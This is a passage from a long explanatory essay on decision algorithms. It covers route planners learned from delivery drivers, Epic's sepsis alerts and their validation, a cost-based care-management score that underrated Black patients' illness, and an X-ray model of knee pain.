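Other evidence suggests caution about computed benchmarks. *When to Match* (2026) reports that shortest-route calculations tend to underestimate delivery times for large batches in heavy traffic, but may overestimate them for small batches because drivers can use shortcuts they know. Yu (2025), in a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, compared couriers' paths with those their system had suggested and found that departures were common but most couriers stayed close to the suggestion.

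### Knowledge, habit and convenience

Suppose every driver on a round postpones the planned third stop until noon. The delivery record would be the same whether they know that the shop opens late, picked up the habit from whoever trained them, or like the café next door.

In *Exploring Factors that Influence Connected Drivers*, Samson and Sumi (2019) recorded 65 trips by 17 motorists, mostly from the Philippines and Japan, and interviewed them about the routes they had rejected. Some drivers thought the app lacked local context or had chosen a road that was unsuitable to drive on. Others didn't know the road, which could make them uneasy but doesn't show that it was slower. The study excluded people who drive for a living, so it can only suggest why couriers might reject a route.

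Drivers can also use local knowledge for their own convenience. In *Don't Fake It If You Can't Make It* (2026), Arora, Choudhary and Kireyev studied a delivery firm whose drivers choose their own order of stops. Some drivers record failed deliveries that they never attempted. According to Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul's summary of an earlier version, drivers were more likely to do this where past attempts had failed, where the customer was unlikely to complain, and where a visit the next day would probably succeed. These drivers seem to know their customers well, and they use that knowledge to save themselves a trip. Showing that a driver knows something the planner doesn't would therefore not show that leaving the planned route helped the customer or the firm.

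In *Integrating driver behavior into last-mile delivery routing*, Dieter, Caron and Schryen of Paderborn University propose a way to tell drivers' local knowledge from their personal preferences. They argue that preferences differ from one driver to the next, whereas a badly placed car park affects everyone, so a pattern that many drivers share is more likely to reflect knowledge than preference. They present this as an assumption and cannot test it, because their data contain neither the planned routes nor the drivers' reasons.

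Averaging over many drivers' routes removes individual quirks, but it preserves shared bad habits along with shared knowledge. The Shanghai couriers, for example, widely shared a tendency to head for the nearest stop, which probably slowed them down. In the Paderborn study, a neural network trained on past routes correctly predicted the driver's next customer 79% of the time. A simple rule of going to the nearest customer, and finishing each cluster of customers before starting another, was right 76% of the time, so most of the network's success required no local knowledge.

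### Learning routes from Amazon's drivers

Amazon and MIT made the best-known attempt to put drivers' knowledge into a route planner with their 2021 Last Mile Routing Research Challenge. *2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (Merchán, Arora and colleagues, 2022) describes the data, 9,184 routes that Amazon drivers completed in five American metropolitan areas in 2018. Competitors studied 6,112 of these routes, then predicted the order of stops on the other 3,072. Amazon had rated every route high, medium or low, using measures of driver experience, customer satisfaction and productivity, and all the test routes were rated high.

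The hope in copying the routes drivers already take was that a planner could offer those routes from the start, and that drivers would be happy to follow them.

The score measured how far a predicted order was from the driver's, based on the positions of the stops and the travel times between them, with 0 for a perfect match. Cook and colleagues, who won the $100,000 first prize, began by comparing 1,107 highly rated routes with the fastest possible ones. The drivers' routes took 12.9% longer, or about 23 minutes. By the standard of the Shanghai study, even the routes Amazon rated best would count as wasteful.

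The winners then looked for rules that the drivers seemed to follow. Amazon divides its delivery areas into small zones, with about seven stops per zone on these routes, and drivers usually finished one zone before starting the next. To predict the order of the zones on a new route, the program found the past route from the same depot that shared the most zones with it, and copied that route's zone order where it could.

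The zone codes showed further patterns. One driver visited zones A-2.1D, A-2.2D and A-2.3D, then A-2.3C, A-2.2C and A-2.1C, going up one row and back down the next. The winners used this pattern to add more rules for keeping each row together and visiting its zones in numerical order, up or down.

To apply the rules, the program starts with a rough route, cuts three or four of its links and reconnects the pieces differently. It keeps the change only if the route gets shorter and the total penalty for broken rules does not rise. It repeats this thousands of times, then ranks the finished routes by travel time in seconds plus 1,500 times the penalty. Breaking a minor rule, with a penalty of 1, therefore counts the same as 25 extra minutes of travel.

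The scores on the 1,107 routes improved as the winners added rules:

| Route | Score (0 is a perfect match) |
|---|---|
| Random order | 0.915 |
| Fastest route | 0.070 |
| Fastest route that finishes each zone before the next | 0.049 |
| With zone order taken from a past route | 0.033 |
| With rows of zones kept together | 0.027 |
| With the zones in each row visited in sequence | 0.020 |
| Fastest route through the zones in the driver's actual order | 0.005 |

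The entry scored 0.0248 on the hidden test routes, where lower is better, well ahead of the runner-up's 0.0353. The winners used no neural network and took 109 seconds to learn from the data, out of the 12 hours allowed.

The last row of the table suggests that the order of zones accounts for most of the measured difference between a driver's route and the fastest one. Knowing about a gate or a pharmacy that opens late would matter mainly within a zone. Such facts would also be hard for a program to learn from the data, because few stops or streets appeared more than once.

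The zone order may not have come from the drivers. Drivers started with routes that Amazon's software proposed and adjusted them on the way, but Amazon did not release the proposals. Cook and colleagues say they can't tell how much their rules reflect drivers' behaviour rather than Amazon's planning. Tidy rows of numbered zones look more like the work of software, though drivers may also find them easy to follow.

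The drivers' extra 23 minutes did little to help them meet promised delivery times. They missed 647 delivery windows on these routes, while a planner that kept zones together but ignored the windows missed just under 700.

The competition also risked target bias because it scored programs on how closely their routes resembled a driver's, as a stand-in for quality. Testing only against highly rated routes reduced this risk, but a program still lost points for correcting a good driver's mistake.

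### From copying routes to inferring reasons

Dieter and colleagues use the same Amazon data but don't simply copy the driver. They first predict the driver's route, T′, and then search for a route T that has a lower cost and satisfies

d(T, T′) ≤ δ

where d measures the difference between the two orders and δ is a limit that the company chooses. At 0 the planner must copy the prediction, and at 1 it can ignore it. Most of the improvement came by a limit of about 0.15, so small changes to the predicted routes captured most of the available gain. That gain was at most 4% when lateness didn't matter, and about 28% when the cost included a heavy penalty for missing a delivery window.

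More recently, Holani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models*, use people's choices to infer what they were minimising. An analyst lists possible rules a driver might follow, and the method estimates how much each one is worth to the driver, together with the costs the driver perceives. The driver who leaves the pharmacy until last takes 19 minutes, according to the planner's data, when she could have taken 14, so "pharmacy last" must be worth at least 5 minutes to her.

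In three case studies, including one with the Amazon routes, predictions improved when costs and rules were learned together. The result is also easier to question than a neural network because a manager can read a rule and ask the driver about it. A high value for a rule still indicates only that drivers follow it, and the rule may be bad.

Incomplete records can make a sensible choice look foolish. According to *ORBITER* (2026), a courier's track shows each stop but not the other orders waiting at the time. The paper reconstructs the list of waiting orders from the times when orders came in and when the courier completed them. Without that list, an analyst might blame a courier for passing a house at ten o'clock even though the order from that house didn't come in until eleven.

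Another approach is to use a language model to assess whether a computed route is practical. *Optimizing delivery for quick commerce factoring qualitative assessment of generated routes* (2025) presents a proof of concept for Indian deliveries, which still needs testing with live data. Such a model may identify routes that are awkward in general, but it won't account for a particular pharmacy's opening hours unless someone supplies them.

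Dieter and colleagues describe the experiment that would help most, which none of these studies ran. A company would give drivers ordinary optimised routes in one condition and routes adjusted to their predicted behaviour in the other, then compare the journeys, customer satisfaction and how often drivers followed the plan. The trial would not show why drivers left the route in each case, so the company would also have to ask them why they skipped a stop, and sometimes call the customer, such as a pharmacy, to check.

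## A sepsis alert tested in a hospital that had not built it

Delivery software usually plans a route before the driver starts delivering, whereas hospital software that predicts sepsis recalculates a patient's risk throughout the stay, using records that doctors and nurses are still writing. If a doctor orders antibiotics because she suspects an infection, the order can raise the patient's risk score, and an alert that follows is based partly on her own suspicion.

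Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. One in three patients who die in an American hospital has it, according to official figures cited in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Doctors treat it with antibiotics and fluids. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which each hour's delay in treatment was associated with a 4% increase in mortality. But the early signs, such as a fever or a fast pulse, have many other causes, and doctors often can't be sure of the diagnosis until later.

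### From patient records to an alert

The Epic Sepsis Model was developed by Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to more than half of American hospitals and health systems. Epic built the first version using data from about 405,000 patient encounters in three health systems. The model uses each patient's vital signs, test results, medications and other record entries to calculate a score from 0 to 100, which it updates about every 15 minutes.

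The first version is a logistic regression, a formula that multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results to a constant. In the simplest form, it converts the total, z, into a score like this:

score = 100 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose a patient's total is −3.5, which gives a score of about 3. His doctor orders an antibiotic, and the order is an input with a weight of 1 (an invented figure). The total rises to −2.5 and the score to about 7.6, although his condition has not changed.

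The software displays an alert when a patient's score reaches a threshold that the hospital sets. Aquino describes a hospital that used a threshold of 6 in the emergency department and 8 on the wards, so the antibiotic order alone would have triggered an alert for this patient in the emergency department but not on a ward.

A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts but misses more cases. In Epic's own results, reported in CAP Today's *Using predictive analytics to gauge sepsis risk* (2019), the positive predictive value (the share of alerts that are correct) was 16% at a threshold of 4 and 50% at a threshold of 40.

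### The test at Michigan Medicine

Hundreds of hospitals were using Epic's sepsis model before independent researchers had tested it properly. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, which had not supplied any of Epic's development data. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%. The study excluded stays in which staff could have received an alert, so alerts could not have changed the treatment in the stays it examined.

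The main measure of accuracy was the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. Some news reports wrongly said that the model classified 63% of patients correctly, which is a different measure that depends on the alert threshold.

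At Michigan's threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of all stays but only 33% of those with sepsis (its sensitivity). In an editorial on the study, Habib (2021) gives its specificity, the share of patients without sepsis whom it correctly did not flag, as 83%.

For 1,000 patients, 7% with sepsis means 70 people. The model flags 33% of them, or about 23. It also wrongly flags 17% of the other 930, or about 158:

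| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 23 | 47 | 70 |
| No sepsis | 158 | 772 | 930 |
| Total | 181 | 819 | 1,000 |

In the study, 12% of alerts were correct (the positive predictive value), so staff would have to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Early coverage put the number at 15 patients because of a mistake in the paper, which the journal corrected in *Errors in Table 2 and Results* (2021).

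Clinicians had usually already noticed the patients with sepsis whom the model flagged. Of these 843 patients, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics, meaning before the onset of sepsis or within three hours after it. Checking eight patients to find one with sepsis could be an excellent use of a nurse's time if nobody had found that patient already, but the model flagged 38 patients for every one whose treatment was late.

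The model also missed most of the patients who needed help. Healthcare Innovation reports that 60% of the 1,709 patients with sepsis whom it failed to flag got timely antibiotics anyway, which leaves roughly 680 who had neither an alert nor prompt treatment. Adding the 183 it did flag brings the number of patients treated late to about 870, of whom the model flagged only about a fifth.

Epic replied that Michigan had set a low threshold, which produces more false alerts. That is a fair objection to the positive predictive value, but a higher threshold could only have lowered the sensitivity, which was already 33%.

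Epic argues more convincingly that its model improves on what hospitals would otherwise use. Many had relied on SIRS, a checklist of signs such as temperature and heart rate. Epic's *For Clinicians, by Clinicians* criticises SIRS because even a woman in labour can meet its criteria. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, the director said that Epic's own analysis had found the model more sensitive than such methods, with alerts for 27% fewer patients. A hospital could reasonably prefer the model to SIRS, but Epic's analysis does not establish that either one helps staff act sooner.

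### Alerts that follow the clinician's suspicion

Karandeep Singh, a physician who led the Michigan study, told the University of Michigan that the two sides had defined sepsis differently; he did not accuse Epic of miscalculating. Epic had identified past cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians had recognised sepsis. This is a kind of target bias, because clinicians sometimes recognise sepsis late or not at all.

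In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested how much the scores depended on what clinicians had already done. They used 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan and treated four kinds of order as signs that clinicians suspected sepsis: antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures and tests for lactate, which can build up in the blood when organs are failing. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, clinicians placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the formal criteria.

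They then scored the model three times, each time leaving out more of the later predictions:

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model did no better than guessing when it was tested on predictions made before any sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. It looked strong when the test included predictions made after the patient already had sepsis.

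Part of this fall occurs because the record contains less information early in a stay, not because the model copies clinicians. To check this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, but the Epic model's fell further. The test also somewhat disadvantages both models because it uses each patient's highest score. A patient whose doctor orders a blood culture in the second hour has only two hours to reach a high score, while a patient who never needs one has the whole stay.

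Even so, the study shows a problem with treating the alert as a second opinion. If a doctor orders antibiotics on a hunch, then sees an alert and becomes more confident, she may be counting her hunch twice, because her order may have raised the score. This is correlation neglect, the mistake of treating one's own evidence and the alert as independent when they rest partly on the same facts. She would learn more from the alert if she knew what the score was before her order.

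The alerts often came too late to prompt treatment. EHRIntelligence describes a study in which clinicians first acted on a suspected infection a median of 68 to 145 minutes before the score reached the higher, more accurate thresholds. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) found a median warning time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments, with a sensitivity of 14.7% and a positive predictive value of 7.6%.

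### Why accuracy changes between hospitals

A model's positive predictive value can change from one hospital to another even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If only 2% of patients had sepsis instead of Michigan's 7%, the same calculation for 1,000 patients would give about 7 correct alerts and 167 false ones, so fewer than 4% of the alerts would be correct.

Sensitivity and specificity usually change too. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals with more than 800,000 patient encounters. The model performed worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. A fast pulse and low blood pressure are unusual in a patient with a sprained wrist, but they are much less informative on a ward where half the patients have them for other reasons.

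Hospitals also differ in what they record. One may run a blood test on nearly everyone at admission, while another orders it only for patients who look ill, so a missing result means different things in the two places. When Niemantsverdriet, Varkila and colleagues tried to move an American septic shock score to a Dutch hospital, they had difficulties with the patient population, the inputs and the definition of the outcome (*Transportability and Implementation Challenges of Early Warning Scores for Septic Shock*, 2022).

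These differences are a good reason to follow Grove and Meehl's advice and tally a formula's hits and misses in each new clinic. At Michigan, the tally showed that the Epic model had little advantage over clinicians.

### Epic's second version

Epic released a revised model in 2022. It replaces the single formula with many small decision trees, each correcting some of the error left by the earlier ones. Hospitals can train it on data from their own past patients. It also uses a different definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3, which requires signs of organ damage around the time of a suspected infection.

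Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested this version on 227,091 encounters in four health systems, all of which had trained it locally. For a fair comparison, they set each system's threshold at the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases:

| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | Threshold | AUROC | Positive predictive value |
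|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science | 6.4% | 29 | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory, Atlanta | 3.5% | 37 | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 35 | 0.92 | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. On the same patients, the old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its positive predictive value from 7% to 14%. The new version also did much better on the test that the old one had failed, in which the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. Its AUROC on those predictions was between 0.80 and 0.90, only slightly lower than when all predictions were counted.

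But the thresholds in the table vary so much that no hospital could safely copy another's. The model also needs a blood count to make reliable predictions in the first hour, so the study excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. In Michigan, this exclusion removed 30% of the sepsis cases.

The results may also overstate the model's accuracy because staff could see its alerts. An infection counted as suspected only if a clinician had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. If an alert led a doctor to do both for a patient whose organs were failing for some other reason, that patient could count as a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk but found no significant change in the sepsis rate after the new version came into use.

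Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by running the new version silently at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the north-eastern United States. Across 198,494 encounters, its AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89. At a threshold of 9, it caught 82% of cases, but it flagged 21% of all encounters, and only 11.4% of those flagged developed sepsis. Even at thresholds that few patients reached, no more than half of those flagged developed sepsis.

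They also repeated Kamran's test and concluded that the model kept its accuracy before clinicians recognised sepsis. That was true for Sepsis-3 when they stopped at the first blood culture or antibiotic order, but when they stopped at the first lactate order, the AUROC fell substantially to 0.75, still well above chance. The new version seems to depend much less on clinicians' suspicions than the old one, but it probably still depends on them somewhat.

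The median warning at that threshold came 3.4 hours before Sepsis-3 onset, but a good clinician might already have acted by then. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of seven hours before that onset. They may have suspected sepsis sooner than a busy doctor would, because they were reading written cases for a study on sepsis.

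The headline figures also cover a patient's whole stay, whereas a nurse has to respond to the current score. Wong and colleagues also judged each score by whether sepsis followed within 12 hours. By that measure, staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduced the number of alerts but did not make the remaining ones more accurate.

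As of August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, according to Epic, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

### Do alerts save lives?

An accurate alert helps only if someone acts on it and the action changes the patient's outcome. The most encouraging evidence comes from a different system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed with nurses and intensive-care doctors. A 2022 study covered five hospitals where TREWS monitored 590,736 patients.

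The researchers focused on 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. They compared patients whose alert was confirmed by a clinician within three hours with those whose alert was not. After adjusting for how ill the patients were and how they presented, they found that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower in the promptly confirmed group, a relative reduction of 18.7%. Those patients also had less organ failure and shorter stays.

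*Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a 2026 review, points out that nobody randomly assigned patients to a fast or slow response. Something other than response speed may therefore explain part of the difference. Roy Adams, one of the study's authors, told Freethink in *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* that the team had tried to control for as many such factors as possible. Even so, a ward where alerts wait more than three hours may be short of staff, and that alone could make its patients do worse. Clinicians may also confirm sepsis fastest in patients whose symptoms are typical and whose infections are easier to treat.

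The study can suggest that a quick response to an alert is better than a slow one. But every patient in this comparison had an alert, so it can't show how these patients would have done in a hospital without TREWS. Some doctors who confirmed an alert promptly might have treated the patient just as quickly without it.

Researchers can answer that question with a trial that assigns alerts at random. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, describes one in Thailand that compared a machine-learning alert with usual care. With the alert, 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour of arriving, versus about 60% without it. The trial provides better evidence than the TREWS study that an alert can speed up treatment, but it took place at a single centre, and faster antibiotics may not lead to fewer deaths.

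Dutta and colleagues cite a before-and-after study of the Epic model in which the odds of dying in hospital with sepsis fell by 44% after the alert was introduced. They think the result is open to serious bias. A hospital that starts looking harder for sepsis will also find milder cases, which lowers the death rate among recorded cases even if nobody's treatment improves. Kamran and colleagues cite another study of the first version that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics. Neither recent test of the second version measured whether it saved lives.

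### When staff disagree with an alert

The alert had a positive predictive value of 12%, so a nurse who dismissed every alert without looking would be right 88% of the time. Alert fatigue develops when staff learn from many false alerts that the next one is probably false too, and stop checking. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. It attributes this to workload as well as to the model's errors.

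Other nurses feel that they have to act on an alert they believe is wrong. In 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California received a sepsis alert for a patient with leukaemia, which can itself cause an abnormal white blood cell count. She was sure, correctly, that he did not have sepsis, but hospital rules required her to follow the sepsis protocol unless a doctor agreed to an override, and she said she could face discipline if she was wrong. She drew his blood, which carried a small risk of infection and added to his bill.

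This is one nurse's account, and she was also a union representative. But she had a good reason for doubting the alert, and it fits the finding that the Epic model did worse in hospitals with more cancer patients. A rule that makes it riskier for nurses to override an alert than to follow it will push them towards commission errors, even when they have noticed that the alert is wrong.

Staff can also be wrong to reject an alert. TREWS asks clinicians to record whether they think the patient has sepsis, and they did so for 89% of alerts. Among patients who had sepsis according to a later review of their records, clinicians confirmed 71% of the alerts they evaluated. For some of the other 29%, the patient may not yet have had sepsis when the clinician looked, but for others the clinician probably dismissed a correct alert.

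## A care-management score that predicted cost instead of illness

Epic's first sepsis model learned to predict when clinicians recognised sepsis, which only roughly matches when patients had it. A score that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care had a similar fault. It predicted how much a patient's care would cost, but the health systems used it as a measure of how ill the patient would be.

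The extra care is called high-risk care management. Patients with complicated illnesses get dedicated nurses, more primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. This is expensive, so health systems use software to find the patients who need it most. By industry estimates, such tools assess about 200 million people in the United States each year.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) used data that outside researchers rarely get, including one such tool's inputs, target and scores, and the patients' later health records. Its main comparison covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. For those above the 55th, the hospital sent extra information to their primary care doctors and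 asked whether the programme would help.

### How lower spending became a lower score

The model used a year of a patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs, to predict the patient's total medical spending in the next year. It did not use race.

Suppose Ann and Ruth have the same four chronic conditions (the figures are invented). Last year Ann saw two specialists and had a planned operation, and her care cost $9,000. Ruth can't easily get time off work or travel to the clinic, so she skipped the specialists and her care cost $7,200. Among the past patients used to train the model, those with fewer visits and procedures in one year tended to cost less in the next, so it predicts $9,000 for Ann and $7,200 for Ruth. If the programme only has room for patients predicted to cost more than $8,000, Ann gets a nurse and Ruth doesn't.

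Ruth could still reach $8,000 if she developed a fifth condition and was hospitalized. She would then have the same score as someone with four conditions and Ann's access to care. If Black patients are more often in Ruth's position, they will be sicker than other patients with the same score.

Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Black patients had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, and at the threshold for automatic enrolment they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

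The cause was a difference in spending. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average. This was easy to miss because Black patients cost more overall, at $8,442 a year against $7,540. But that was only 12% more, and they had 58% more active chronic conditions. Black patients had fewer planned visits and more emergency ones.

Insured patients still faced the obstacles of transport, childcare and inflexible jobs. Discrimination and mistrust may also have played a part. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor. Patients accepted more of the recommended preventive care when the doctor was Black.

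The score was fair as a forecast of spending. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 and white patients $34,059. Ruth costs $7,200 the next year, as predicted, so anyone who checks the model against her bills will conclude that it was right. Adding race as an input would not help, since it would only let the model predict her low spending more precisely.

The same gap exists beyond one hospital. *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) used national survey data for 2015 and 2016 and found that Black people in the highest spending group were considerably sicker than white people in that group. The tool's manufacturer repeated the hospital analysis on about 3.7 million of its own commercially insured patients and confirmed the result.

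### Choosing a different target

To see how much the target mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same inputs, again without race. Each model predicted a different outcome, and they compared the patients whom each one placed in the top 3%:

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of active chronic conditions in the top group | Black share of the top group |
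|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those it ranked highest-risk. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, which matters if the programme exists to save money. Predicting cost was a defensible choice for that purpose, and most of the industry did the same. But care management saves money mainly by preventing crises that put people in hospital, so even a manager who cares only about the budget has a reason to predict avoidable cost rather than total cost.

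The paper's abstract gives a larger rise in the Black share, from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers produced this figure without changing the score's target, by repeatedly replacing a healthier white patient just above the original score's threshold with a sicker Black patient below it, until the two were equally ill. The swaps rely on illnesses recorded during the year the score was meant to predict, so no real score could achieve this rise. The rise from 14.1% to 26.7% is a better guide to what a hospital could gain.

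The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost. Under the original score, Black patients in the manufacturer's national data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The new target cut that excess by 84%, to 7,758. This test used past records, so it doesn't show how many more Black patients got a nurse.

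Target bias also affects scores unrelated to money. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a model that predicts whether a doctor has diagnosed a patient with diabetes. People who seldom see a doctor can have diabetes without a diagnosis, so the model underestimates risk for everyone, but most for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. Obermeyer and colleagues write in a later guide, quoted in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021), that in their experience aiming at the wrong target is "far more common" than the other main kind of algorithmic bias.

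A hospital that can't get a better target than cost may still be able to reduce the harm. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) reanalyzed the care-management data and found that a model trained on cost could become both fairer and more accurate about medical need when it had fewer inputs. Although extra inputs normally help, some, such as the distance to the nearest clinic, may predict spending well and illness hardly at all. A model that uses them gets better at predicting spending rather than illness.

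### What doctors' discretion corrected

The programme let doctors use local knowledge that could make up for the score's errors. Ruth's doctor, for example, might know that she misses appointments because of her job and that her diabetes is getting worse, and could then enrol her despite a middling score.

To measure how much doctors corrected, Obermeyer and colleagues compared the patients who actually enrolled, 1.3% of the sample, with those whom other rules would have chosen:

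| How patients enter the programme | Black share | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Sickest by predicted health among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Sickest by predicted health overall | 29.2% | 7.6% |

The second row shows what would have happened if doctors had followed only the score. Their actual choices raised the Black share by 0.9 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. Using predicted health to choose among patients with the same scores would have raised it by 8.6 points. By that measure, doctors corrected about a tenth as much as a better target would have.

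The doctors did even worse on the measure in the last column. The patients who enrolled had no more chronic illness than a random draw from patients with similar scores would have had, so whatever the doctors knew about their patients did not lead them to the sickest ones.

This comparison is a little unfair to the doctors. Enrolment also depended on administrative rules, such as which practice a patient used and whether they lived in a nursing home. A doctor might also reasonably choose a less sick patient who would make good use of a nurse over a very sick one whom the programme could not help. But that would explain why doctors corrected so little of the racial gap only if Black patients were also less likely to benefit, and nothing in the study suggests that they were.

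A more likely explanation is that the doctors overlooked the same patients whom the score underrated. Doctors know least about people who seldom come in, and a cost model underrates them. Black patients made fewer outpatient visits than white patients (4.3 a year against 4.9) although they were sicker. The hospital also asked doctors only about patients who scored above the 55th percentile, so the doctors would not have reviewed anyone who scored lower.

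Discretion can also widen a gap. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of algorithmic advice in courts, describes a sentencing study in which judges' departures from the advice were associated with longer sentences for Black defendants, while traits such as youth or employment might earn leniency. A hospital would be unwise to rely on its doctors' overrides to prevent discrimination.

### When the experts' own measure is the problem

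Both the cost score and its remedy are based on the assumption that doctors' records of illness are a sound standard. Emma Pierson and colleagues questioned a similar standard in a 2021 study of knee pain.

Black patients with knee osteoarthritis, a disease that wears down the joint, report more pain than white patients. Radiologists grade the damage on an X-ray from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren-Lawrence scale. Most of the difference in pain remains among patients with the same grade. One natural conclusion is that the extra pain comes from outside the knee, for example from stress, and that surgery would do little for it.

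Pierson and colleagues suspected that the grade missed something, because researchers had developed it decades earlier in white British populations. They trained a neural network on 2,877 patients to predict, from a knee X-ray, the pain that the patient had reported in that knee. They then tested it on 1,295 other patients.

Black patients in the test group reported pain 10.6 points worse than other patients' on a 100-point scale. Among patients with the same Kellgren-Lawrence grade, the gap was still 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for only 9% of it. Among patients with the same score from the network, the gap shrank to 6.1 points, so the network's score accounted for 43% of it. The standard grade therefore missed something visible in the X-rays that was associated with the extra pain.

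The network must have learned more than race, because it predicted pain better than the grade did among Black patients and among other patients separately. Otherwise, its result might have come only from recognising race in the image and predicting more pain for Black patients. *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (2026) points out that other models can identify race from chest X-rays in which people see no sign of it.

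The result also depended on which patients were in the training data. When Pierson and colleagues removed every Black patient, the network explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did. When they used equally large training sets that included Black patients, it explained 4.9 times as much as the grade.

Reported pain is also an imperfect target, since it depends on mood and on how people use a scale. The design limits this problem because the network's only input was the X-ray, so it could learn only the part of pain that showed up there. That part is small, since the network explained 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade. Nobody knows which features of the image the network relied on.

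The practical effect may still be large. In a simulation, the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for a replacement doubled from 11% to 22% when patients with severe pain were selected by a high network score instead of a high grade. No one has shown that those patients would do better after surgery.

Expert convention can cause bias here even if every radiologist applies the grade perfectly. A model trained to match their grades would miss whatever the grade misses. A radiologist who checked the pain network against the grade would be most tempted to override the network when it had detected something the grade missed.

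Another example is the equation for kidney function that doctors used as standard practice. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* explains that the equation included an adjustment implying that Black people had healthier kidneys than otherwise similar white people, which could delay Black patients' access to a transplant.

Medicine has been reconsidering race adjustments since about 2019, but at least 42 clinical calculators use race or ethnicity, according to *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed*. Removing race from all of them would not reliably reduce disparities, because a calculator can widen or narrow disparities with or without race, depending on how doctors use it.

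### Newer tests of models and clinicians

Language models pose a further difficulty because they have no single target that a hospital can inspect and replace. *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026) lists earlier studies that found race-based reasoning in models' answers to medical questions and demographic bias in clinical recommendations from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

Cleaning up the training text may not be enough to remove bias. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) examined a 2019 model trained on hospital notes. The audit put different combinations of race and gender into 98 clinical sentences and recorded which words the model then predicted. About two-thirds of the significant associations went against the pattern in the notes, as did 80% of those for Black patients. Much of the bias apparently came from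 the model itself rather than the notes. The model is old and the audit tested word predictions, so this is weak evidence about the treatment advice a current model would give.

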